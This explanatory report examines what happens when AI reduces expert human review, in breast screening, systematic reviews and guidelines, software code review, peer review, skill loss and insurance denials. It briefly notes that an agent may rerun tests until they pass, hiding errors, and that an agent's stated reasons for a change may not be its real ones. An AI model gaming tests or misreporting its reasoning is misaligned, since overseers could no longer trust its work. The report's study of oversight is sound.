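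This uncertainty also affects the trial's most impressive accuracy measure. Radiologists with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers known after two years, compared with 73.8 percent for those without it. Finding a harmless cancer raises this figure, but missing one doesn't lower it, because nobody learns it was there. The number of interval cancers doesn't have this bias, and it shows a smaller and less certain benefit.

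An average can also hide a weakness in one kind of case. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI, compared with 40 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram and are more likely than most to appear between screenings. If an AI system consistently gave them low scores, it would send the most difficult scans to a single reader.

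### Why the result may not hold elsewhere

The MASAI trial used AI both to decide how many radiologists read each scan and to mark suspicious spots, so it can't show that the second radiologist contributed nothing. Two radiologists who both had the AI's help might have found still more cancers, though this would have taken nearly twice as much radiologist time.

The designers also hoped that a high score would make radiologists look harder and that a low score would prevent false alarms. This makes use of reviewers' tendency to miss rare targets, which usually makes them less accurate. But it also means that radiologists are least alert when the AI has wrongly given a cancer a low score.

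The radiologists often overruled the AI. They had instructions to recall every woman whose scan was in roughly the highest-risk 1 percent, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9 percent of the 655 women in this group. If the AI had decided alone, about 400 more women would have had further tests, and false alarms could have risen by about half.

Of these 16 radiologists, 14 had read screening scans for more than five years, and 11 read over 5,000 a year. The trial also used a single AI system and one manufacturer's scanners. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows why equipment and location matter. Its researchers connected Google's mammography AI to 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service without letting it affect care. The data differed enough from earlier data that they had to adjust the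 threshold at which the AI flagged a scan. A hospital that copied MASAI's procedure without checking the threshold on its own data could give too many high-risk scans only one reading.

Screening programmes that have adopted AI report results like MASAI's. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans while radiologists did a third less reading. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither country randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI, so differences in patients, equipment or staff could explain part of the improvement.

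### Scans that no radiologist reads

At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial doesn't show what would happen without an expert. Gommers told the Lancet's press office that the trial did not support replacing health professionals with AI.

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, in which AI declared low-risk scans normal without any human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. This cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6 percent. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but recalls also rose, from 48 to 55 per 1,000.

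ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that every scan in the study also went through standard double reading by two radiologists. ScreenPoint sells the AI system and benefits from favourable results, but the design was sensible. It protected the women and let the researchers see which cancers radiologists found among the scans the AI would have cleared. A cancer that the AI and both radiologists missed, though, would become visible only in later years.

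The British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* used a similar safeguard. Two people read every scan, and the researchers calculated afterwards what would have happened if AI had replaced some of the readings. The version that saved the most work would have cut it by 44 percent and missed one cancer that double reading had found. A more cautious version would have cut it by 37 percent and missed none. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read a scan the same way if they knew nobody else would look at it. They might be more careful, or they might trust the AI to be the second reader.

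An even larger trial planned in Britain will also have a human expert read every image. University of Warwick's *EDITH* describes a study of 660,000 women that will compare standard reading with two AI-assisted procedures and follow the women for a further four years. Recruitment had not begun in November 2025, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), so the results on later cancers are many years away.

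*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for diabetic eye disease, and no specialist checked its readings at the clinic. The software detected 87.2 percent of those who had the disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those who didn't. That would be a poor result if the software replaced a specialist who missed fewer cases, but a good one for patients who would otherwise have had no examination.

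An expert who makes the final decision can also cause errors. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested AI in place of the second reader on old scans from 50,000 NHS patients, with experts settling disagreements. Overall accuracy was acceptably close to that of two human readers. The experts dismissed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it when it flagged some women whose cancers appeared later.

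### Automated reviews of medical research

Doctors often rely on a systematic review, which collects and assesses all the studies on a question, before they change a treatment. Usually two people separately choose the studies and extract the data, and this can take a year or more.

Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, tested whether an agent pipeline called otto-SR could do most of the work of a systematic review. In two days, they used it to reproduce and update 12 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous methods. In the typical review, otto-SR wrongly excluded no studies and found two eligible ones that the Cochrane reviewers had probably missed. Its updates made a result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one.

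These results suggest that two human reviewers are a less reliable safeguard than people assume. But even with a median of zero wrongly excluded studies, one of the 12 reviews could have wrongly excluded several. The comparison also doesn't show whether the three changed conclusions would have helped or harmed patients. If doctors adopted a treatment because of a mistaken review, it could take years for anyone to notice the harm, and longer to trace it to the review.

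### What the GUIDE experiment can attribute to experts

A later system, GUIDE (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026), keeps experts in the process but takes much less of their time. It helps write clinical guidelines, which turn evidence into recommendations. The system drafts a precise version of the clinical question, and an expert corrects it. Pairs of agents then search for studies, select them, extract data and rate the quality of the evidence. A rule-based AI reviewer compares the two agents' answers and refers disagreements to an expert. Finally, a panel of agents drafts a recommendation for human experts to decide on.

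The researchers tested GUIDE on 12 questions that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had already answered in its eye-care guidelines. GUIDE took an average of 162 minutes per question, including 47 minutes of expert time. The researchers then repeated the analysis without the experts.

| | Full system with an expert | Agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies that it kept | 89% | 80% |
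| Kept studies that were relevant | 85% | 66% |
| Data extracted correctly | 98% | 85% |
| Ratings of the evidence that matched NICE's | 86% | 69% |
| Draft recommendations that matched NICE's exactly | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

Agents made some mistakes that experts readily notice. When a trial's report contained the word "sealed", agents tended to conclude that the researchers had properly concealed which treatment each patient would get next. Experts saw that the report didn't explain how the researchers had concealed this, and marked the report down.

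Even so, we can't tell from the table how much of the difference is due to the experts. The "agents alone" version also lacked the AI reviewer and the assistant that turned experts' instructions into commands, and it used one agent at each step instead of two. A second agent can supply a number that the first one missed, so part of the improvement in data extraction may be due to the second agent rather than the experts. The researchers could get a much better estimate of what the experts add by testing a version that keeps the paired agents and the AI reviewer but lets a third agent settle disagreements, then comparing it with the full system.

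In the experiment, the agents disagreed about whether to include 22 articles, and the expert's decision matched the original guideline for 21 of them. Choosing between the two agents' answers at random would have matched about 11, since one of the two had to agree with the guideline each time. The experts clearly did better, although as senior specialists they may have remembered some of the guidelines' contents.

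Experts were much less useful when nothing prompted them to look. The AI reviewer reported only disagreements, so the expert was not told when both agents left out the same number. In the 12 eye-care tests, these shared omissions were the only errors left in the extracted data, and they affected only 2 percent of the items. When Lin and colleagues tried GUIDE on 20 questions from four other specialties, again with an experienced doctor, the system omitted 19 percent of the data, which is worse than the agents did alone on the eye-care questions. An organisation that sends experts only the cases on which agents disagree therefore needs another way to find the mistakes that agents share.

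### Three hours instead of 23 days

Lin and colleagues also used GUIDE to update a 2017 NICE recommendation about lenses for cataract patients. Two specialists worked with the system for 65 minutes, and the whole update took just over three hours. A separate group doing the same update without GUIDE spent 138 hours selecting studies, extracting data and rating evidence, and an eight-member committee then took three days to agree on a recommendation. That update took 23 days in total.

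The specialists who worked with GUIDE made some important decisions early on. Its first search returned 9,740 records, which they cut to 1,111 by limiting the search to randomised trials and systematic reviews. They also added costs, which the system had left out, to the list of outcomes. In the end, both groups replaced NICE's advice against lenses that focus at several distances with advice to consider them.

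Fifteen outside experts then rated the recommendations without knowing who had produced them. They gave the GUIDE version an average of 3.73 out of 5 and the human version 3.87. This difference is small, but with so few raters, the experiment could have missed a real gap of more than half a point. The raters also judged only the final recommendation, so a missing study or a wrong number behind it might not have affected their scores. Nobody has yet followed patients treated according to either version, so the experiment is stronger evidence that experts accept the faster process than that the process is safe.

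### A company that doubled its code

Software provides far more cases, but the measures of quality are weaker. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests from the 802 developers rose to 2.09 times their earlier number. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

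Human reviewers still had more to do than before. For every 100 pull requests at the start, people reviewed 89. If all the percentages apply to the same months, there were later 209 pull requests, and people reviewed about 142 of them, or about 60 percent more than before. The number without human review rose sixfold, from 11 to about 67. The researchers conclude that the company kept up by letting more pull requests skip human review, and that reviewers had not become faster.

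The share of pull requests that developers merged hardly changed. AI-written changes were as likely to be merged as others, although they were larger, with a median of 66 changed lines compared with 41. The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence of quality, because the company had changed the requirements for merging. The merge rate could have held steady even if quality had fallen.

Reverts are somewhat better evidence because they reflect a problem that someone found after the merge. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so the share of changes that developers undid fell by about a fifth. The Claude Code team's figures on its own reverts could also mean that the average change became safer while failures rose overall.

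The AI-written changes that people did review received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to a merge. Their larger size may explain some of this. The differences could also mean that the unreviewed changes contained problems a person would have raised, unless developers left only the simplest changes unreviewed.

The study would probably have detected a sudden increase in obvious failures, but it is much less likely to have detected a security flaw that nobody has exploited yet, or code that becomes hard to change a year later. The estimate for reverts uses the company's level of AI use in April 2026, so changes from that spring had only a few months to cause problems before the paper appeared in July. The company also had no comparison group that kept full human review, so better AI models may have hidden the effect of weaker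 review.

### How widely software teams have cut human review

Other companies have made similar changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the person who wrote the code formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor produced.

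Review fell much more for contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators". Before coding agents came into use, other people reviewed about half of their pull requests, but that share later fell below 30 percent. Among projects active throughout the period, the share fell to a low of 40 percent. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined, which suggests that reviewers paid less attention even when they did review.

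*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that a person had written with AI were closed without any explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the codebase got their AI-assisted pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. When people wrote the code alone, these contributors waited longer than core members. A risk-based system would give their AI-assisted work more scrutiny, since they generally know least about what a change might break. The pattern would be less worrying if they mostly used AI for small corrections, and the researchers recommend studying which tasks they take on.

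Both studies show that the conditions for more errors to go undetected are common, but neither measured whether the unreviewed code contained more faults.

A company that judges by its number of merged changes may also overestimate what it gains from cutting review. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had increased coding activity far more than releases of finished software. The additional code may be held up by work that agents haven't sped up, such as integration and final testing, or much of it may have little value. Either way, a company that doubles its merged changes probably doesn't double what its customers receive.

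### AI in scientific peer review

Machine-learning conferences have run some of the largest experiments with AI in peer review. The best-designed one took place at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025 (ICLR 2025). Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*

The organisers randomly selected more than 20,000 reviews and offered the reviewers feedback from an AI system. The system pointed out vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers were free to ignore the feedback, and 27 percent of those who received it revised their reviews. The revised reviews were on average 80 words longer, and researchers who didn't know which version had been revised found them more informative than the originals.

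This is good evidence that AI can help people write clearer reviews, but not that a conference could manage with fewer reviewers, since the same people still read every paper. A longer review can repeat the reviewer's original mistake in more detail. To learn whether the feedback improved decisions, someone would have to find out which papers later turned out to be wrong, and most published papers are never tested that way.

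The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added an AI-written review to the human reviews of papers for its 2026 conference, AAAI-26. The AI review had no score, and people still made the decisions. Authors and reviewers can judge whether such a review is useful, but their opinions can't reveal an error that both the AI and the human reviewers missed.

A conference could test shortened review by sending the same papers to two separate panels, one with three human reviewers and one with two and an AI. Some of the papers could contain serious errors that the organisers had planted with the authors' consent. The organisers would know within weeks how many planted errors each panel had found. For the remaining papers, they would have to wait for corrections, retractions and failed attempts to repeat the results, which might take five years or more.

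## What happens to skill and shared knowledge when experts stop reviewing

Young scientists learn to tell a sound study from a weak one partly by reviewing papers. If a conference replaced one of its three reviewers with an AI, it could catch just as many planted errors as before and still give young scientists less of this practice. The loss wouldn't show up in the error count until those scientists became the senior reviewers.

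Nobody has measured what happens to experts' skill when they stop reviewing. The closest evidence is about doctors and programmers who used AI in their own work, so it applies to reviewers only by analogy.

### Staying ready for the rare case

This worry long predates language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers were replacing human operators because they considered people unreliable. The designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, who then had to watch the machine and take over when something went wrong.

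Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at the two jobs it leaves them, which are monitoring the plant and taking over when needed. People can't watch attentively for long when almost nothing happens. Their manual skill fades without use. Knowledge they rarely use also becomes harder to recall, and they learn whether a strategy works only by trying it and seeing the result. Operators also tend to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, so they need more skill than they did when they ran it every day.

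She noticed that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to step in. She suggested regular periods of manual control and simulator practice, though nobody can program a simulator with a fault they haven't thought of.

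Loss of skill is mainly a problem for the view that experts should review only risky work, because that approach depends on experts staying good at review. Suppose an engineer reviews 20 changes a week and 5 percent are faulty, so she sees about one faulty change a week. Agents then start writing the changes, only 2 percent are faulty, and a classifier sends her four of the 20. She will see a faulty change about once every 12 weeks if the classifier picks at random, or about once every two and a half weeks if it picks perfectly. Good routing therefore keeps reviewers in better practice, but nobody knows how much practice they need to maintain their skill.

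The comparison with a control room has limits, because a code reviewer can usually take an hour to think, whereas a pilot may have seconds. Bainbridge's argument fits better when a live service fails and the engineer on duty has to repair code that no person has read.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Four Polish clinics began using AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The clinics were in a trial that assigned AI help by examination date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared unaided examinations in the three months before AI arrived with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

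The study's main measure was the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| | Colonoscopies | Patients with an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas in unaided examinations fell by six percentage points, though the true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5. At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients instead of 145. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. In a commentary in the same journal, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

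Others were less convinced. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London (not the software engineer quoted elsewhere), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Doctors may have found less because they were busier, not because they had lost skill. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. Differences between the autumn and winter patients could also have affected the comparison.

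The last row of the table adds to the doubt, because it shows that even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before AI was introduced. They may have lost skill, and the AI may have made up for only part of the loss. But a heavier workload, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also have lowered both rates measured after AI was introduced.

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost a habit rather than a skill. Someone used to seeing suspicious spots marked on the screen might search less thoroughly without the marks. Clinics could test this by switching the software off for a few months, because a habit would probably recover within weeks, while a lost skill would take longer to rebuild.

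These doctors still carried out every examination themselves. An expert who stops reviewing a whole category of work gets no practice at it, so if the Polish figures reflect a real loss of skill, they may understate the effect of compressed review.

### Learning with an assistant that knows the answer

The Polish doctors already had the skill, whereas *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI help prevents people from acquiring one. The participants were 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it and were all told to work as fast as possible. Half could use a chat assistant that would write the whole solution if asked.

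All the participants then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and understanding the library's concepts. The researchers considered these the skills a person needs to supervise AI-written code. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, with the largest gap on debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could have been chance. The gap in scores is unlikely to be chance, but with so few participants its true size could be from about 4 to 30 points. Anthropic sells coding agents, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

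Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of every session and identified six ways of using the assistant. Average quiz scores were between 65 and 86 percent among people who asked only about concepts, asked for explanations along with the code, or had the assistant generate code and then worked to understand it. Averages were between 24 and 39 percent among people who handed over the whole task, relied on the assistant more and more, or repeatedly asked it to fix their errors.

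The participants chose how they used the AI, so the programmers who asked about concepts may have been the ones who would have learned most anyway. The AI group also had only 26 people, about four per pattern. These results therefore don't establish that AI does no harm as long as people ask it questions. A follow-up could randomly assign some people to get an explanation with every piece of code and others to get the code alone.

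The researchers think the programmers without AI learned more because they had to resolve errors alone. An agent that keeps running the tests until they pass would hide most of those errors from its user. Reviewing the finished code could restore some of the learning if the reviewer has to work out why the code is correct, but skimming it probably wouldn't.

The quiz came right after the tasks and covered only one library, so the experiment can't show what happens over a career. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years. They missed a chance to learn one tool, which is a much smaller loss than never learning to program well.

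### Who understands the program

Review also spreads understanding within a team. Bacchelli and Bird cite earlier work at Microsoft by Sutherland and Venolia, who found that people in review discussions mainly explained why they had designed something a certain way. These explanations are useful later because many of the problems developers face come from not knowing the reasons behind a change. Osmani describes this shared understanding as an unplanned side effect of review, in which teams learned how their system fitted together because they had to read one another's changes.

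In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called a theory, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. Programmers who have the theory can explain how the program relates to the real-world activity it supports, why each part is the way it is, and how to change it without spoiling the design.

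Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. A second team wanted to extend it and had the full code, thorough documentation and advice from the first team, but it often proposed additions that ignored facilities the design already had. The first team saw the problem at once and could suggest simple alternatives. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without the first team's guidance, the original structure was still visible, but patches had made it largely useless. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program continues to run.

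The Claude Code team takes nearly the opposite view. No one on the team has a complete mental model of the product, and the team doesn't think anyone needs one, according to @IT, though Wang and coauthors acknowledge that building shared understanding is one of code review's two jobs. An engineer who wants to understand part of the code asks Claude, which produces an explanation in a few minutes. Much of the team also works in open channels, where anyone can see and comment on what colleagues are building.

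Some of this is hard to dispute. Few people had a complete mental model of any large system before agents existed, and Naur's argument requires only that the team holds the theory of the program between them. Written documentation goes out of date, but an agent can explain the current code without taking a senior colleague's time. A new engineer might hesitate to ask a busy person the same question four times, but can ask an agent as often as necessary.

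claudenews (2026), in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, objects that getting by without a complete model most of the time is different from never needing one. The anonymous blogger also asks how anyone would notice a confident but wrong explanation when Claude wrote both the code and the explanation. This is a fair question whoever asks it. A person who already half understands the code might see that something doesn't fit, but a person who has never read it has nothing to compare the explanation with.

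Claude can work out what the code does by reading it, but Naur's argument also suggests that it may not be able to work out why the code was written that way. The code may contain no trace of the alternatives someone rejected or the customer complaint that led to an odd exception. If the agent's reasoning is no longer available, any later explanation of why it made a change is partly a guess. Teams could reduce this problem by saving the original request and the agent's reasons with each change, but they would still need to check that the stated reasons were the real ones.

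Osmani co-wrote the Claude Code team's post, but he has also warned about the same danger. In an essay summarised in Clubic's *Un ingénieur de Claude Code alerte sur les compétences*, he describes engineers who read one answer properly, skim the next and then look only at the structure of the one after that. The code looks clean and the tests pass, but when someone has to modify the system, nobody understands it any more.

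The team's falling revert rate is weak evidence that its engineers still understand the system, because they could spend a year losing that understanding before they needed it. A better measure would be how long they take to repair a serious failure in code that nobody has read, particularly if Claude's first explanation is wrong.

Other professions depend on shared understanding too, though they rarely write so much of it down. A law partner who reads every brief knows what the firm has already argued before a particular judge. If agents draft and check the briefs, the firm could take contradictory positions in two cases without any lawyer realising. Software could search for contradictions, but someone would have to think to ask for the search.

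### How juniors become reviewers

In most professions, people learn to judge work by having their own work judged. A junior programmer submits a change and a colleague explains what is wrong with it. After enough of these comments, the junior starts to anticipate them, then begins reviewing others' changes and sees mistakes they would never have made themselves. Radiology residents go through similar stages as senior radiologists correct their readings of scans, and so do junior lawyers as partners mark up their drafts.

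A company that gives its routine work to agents removes the tasks juniors usually start with. If it also replaces reviewers with AI, juniors lose the next stage, which is learning to review work. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) mentions a post by an engineer who, two weeks into a job at a large company, was spending whole days pressing enter on code that nobody reads. More than eight million people saw the post. This is one person's account, but that engineer was getting little practice at writing or judging code.

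AI reviewers could also teach. They can comment on a junior's work in detail at any hour, and a junior who learns from the comments may improve faster than one who waits two days for a colleague. But AI reviewers can't easily pass on knowledge that exists only in colleagues' heads, such as which customers depend on a strange feature. It is also unclear whether a junior will think as hard about a comment when an agent offers to make the fix.

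Some economists suspect that companies are already hiring fewer juniors because of AI. In an August 2026 update to their "Canaries" research on American employment, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. If that gap lasts, there will be fewer experienced reviewers in ten years, however well companies train the juniors they hire.

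Companies may be hiring fewer juniors because of remote work rather than AI. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, including programming, can be done from home, and remote work makes juniors harder to train, so companies might hire fewer of them even if AI didn't exist. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) found that software engineers at a large American company received 22 percent more online feedback if they worked in the same building as all their teammates than if they had distant teammates. This advantage largely disappeared when the offices closed during the pandemic.

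The employment figures also don't measure whether anyone stopped reviewing. A company might hire fewer juniors and review all their work carefully, or hire as many as before and let agents approve everything the juniors submit. The second company would have better employment figures, although its juniors might learn less.

### Skills that people may no longer need

Perhaps some of these skills should disappear. Most programmers never read the machine code that their compilers produce, and few people think they should. If agents become as dependable as compilers, finding bugs in Python code may become a specialist skill. Experts could spend the time they save on work that agents do badly, such as deciding what a customer needs.

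Osmani expects every industry to stop reading most of its code line by line once it has another good reason to trust that code. But he points out that engineers could certify older code generators because they behaved predictably, whereas an agent may give different answers to the same request. People therefore have to trust the checks around the agent, and someone has to be able to judge those checks.

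Supervising Claude takes the programming skills that heavy use of Claude may weaken. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision" in a study of 132 of its own engineers and researchers, Clubic reports. The paradox would disappear if people no longer needed to supervise Claude, but the evidence on agents' finished work and on AI reviewers doesn't support that yet. Until it does, an organisation that lets these skills fade is relying on agents to improve faster than its experts lose their skills.

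Osmani recommends writing some code without an agent once a week and listing once a month what you have stopped doing, so that you can decide which losses to accept. Before giving an agent a serious task, he writes down his own hypothesis, because a well-written answer makes it hard to imagine a different one. These precautions resemble Bainbridge's advice about regular manual control and seem sensible, but nobody has tested whether an hour or two of practice a week is enough to maintain a reviewer's skill.

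A company with many teams could run a much better test than any so far. It would randomly assign some teams to keep full human review and others to review only risky changes, then follow both groups for a year or two. At the start and the end, every engineer would look, without AI, for faults planted in unfamiliar code. They would also answer questions like Naur's about their own system, such as why a part exists and what would break without it. New hires should take the same tests, since cutting review may most harm people who never had the skill.

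If scores varied as much as they did on Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the company would need about 330 engineers in each group to reliably detect a loss of five points, and more if teammates tended to score alike. Only a few employers could manage this alone, though several could pool their results.

The tests should also include a session with agents available, because that is how engineers will work. If engineers who had stopped reviewing did worse alone but did as well with an agent as those who had continued, the lost skill might matter only when the agent was wrong or unavailable. Some of the agent's answers in that session should be wrong, to test whether engineers who had stopped reviewing can still spot the errors.

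## Who answers for an error no expert looked at

An engineer who has lost the skill to judge a change can still approve it, and the approval will look the same in the records as one from an engineer who has that skill. Sign-off is supposed to identify a person whom others can question about the work, and whom a court or licensing board can punish for carelessness. It also gives anyone harmed by a decision someone to appeal to. Signers are careful partly because they know they may be questioned.

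All of this depends on the signer having examined the work. If they didn't, they can't explain the decision, and an appeal may be the first time anyone looks at the case. The best-documented examples come from health insurance and law.

### Denials signed in batches

In late 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary." The denial letter carried the signature of a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to judge claims. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal records that she had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

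Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepts for each illness. According to former employees, doctors then sign the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. At five minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 doctors working full time for those two months.

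PxDx is much simpler than an agent pipeline, but its doctors were in the same position as anyone who approves an agent's work without reading it.

Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna often just paid the smaller claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim, probably less than a proper review would have cost. Expert review had therefore protected patients even when no reviewer caught a mistake, because it made small claims too expensive to deny.

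Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the blood test, an independent doctor read his file and found the test justified. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. According to ProPublica, patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure, and about 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. This doesn't mean that 80 percent of PxDx denials were wrong, because those refusals were a different kind of decision and people probably appeal when they have a strong case. If only 5 percent of patients appeal, nobody finds out how many PxDx denials were wrong.

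Cigna disputes this account. In a statement quoted in Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (2025), it said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost treatments and is "not powered by AI or an algorithm." It said nobody is refused care because the review happens after treatment. It also said that most patients pay nothing extra when Cigna denies a claim.

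### Proving that nobody looked

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, since they could approve or deny each claim. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed in March 2025. He wrote that Cigna could not read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button," Hilton reports. He added in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) that, as alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

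At that stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The ruling therefore suggests how a court would treat a nominal review, but it doesn't establish that Cigna's reviews were nominal. Cigna (2025) denies that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law.

Three of the six plaintiffs lost part of their case because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their claims, and they had nothing to contradict it. The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, according to Courthouse News. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that other insurers have also denied using an algorithm on plaintiffs' claims, and that patients struggle to prove otherwise. Patients see only a letter with a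 doctor's name on it, and the insurer holds the records of what the doctor opened and for how long.

By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had set the trial for November 2027. Cigna had denied a claim from one of the two plaintiffs in February 2018, so he could wait almost ten years for a verdict.

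### A clinician for every denial

California responded to such systems with a 2024 law, SB 1120. It bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and leaves those decisions to a licensed professional competent in the clinical issues. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), insurers must also disclose how they oversee these tools, review their performance periodically and open them to inspection. The insurer or health plan faces the penalties, and a health plan that wilfully violates the law commits a crime.

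The inspections may matter more than the rule about doctors. California law already allowed only a qualified professional to deny care as unnecessary, and the Cigna plaintiffs relied on that older rule. The department's guidance sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't list what the doctor has to read, so a doctor who accepts the software's recommendation after 20 seconds might still count as having made the decision. An inspector could ask how often doctors overrule the software, which no single patient could find out.

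Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, is trying a similar safeguard on a larger scale. In January 2026 it began WISeR, a six-year pilot in six states in which private companies use AI to judge requests for treatments such as steroid injections for back pain. A licensed clinician must review every denial, according to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The companies earn a share of what their denials save, but lose that payment if an appeal succeeds. CMS can also cut their pay for inaccurate or late decisions, or expel them from the pilot.

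EFF, a digital rights group, sued for records of the pilot and found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent. Suppose a company earns $100 for each denial that stands, and patients overturn 10 percent of the wrongful ones. A wrongful denial still brings in $90 on average, or $81 after the largest quality cut. When an appeal succeeds, the company loses the fee but is no worse off than if it had approved the request, apart from its handling costs. Medicare's own actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible," according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

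Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. These numbers alone don't show that the denials were wrong, since Medicare chose treatments it considers prone to waste. Researchers who compared the six states with the rest of the country found that spinal steroid injections fell by 15 percent and the other targeted services by 19.5 percent. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they can't yet tell whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary," according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026).

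The evidence of delay is clearer. Senator Cantwell's office reported that approvals at the University of Washington's hospitals took 15 to 20 days, up from one to three before the pilot. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that CMS's findings against Virtix concerned lateness and other operational problems, not the accuracy of its AI. Healthcare Dive reports that Virtix said it had received no corrective action plan. Late decisions are easy to find because every request has a date, but someone has to reread the patient's file to find a careless denial.

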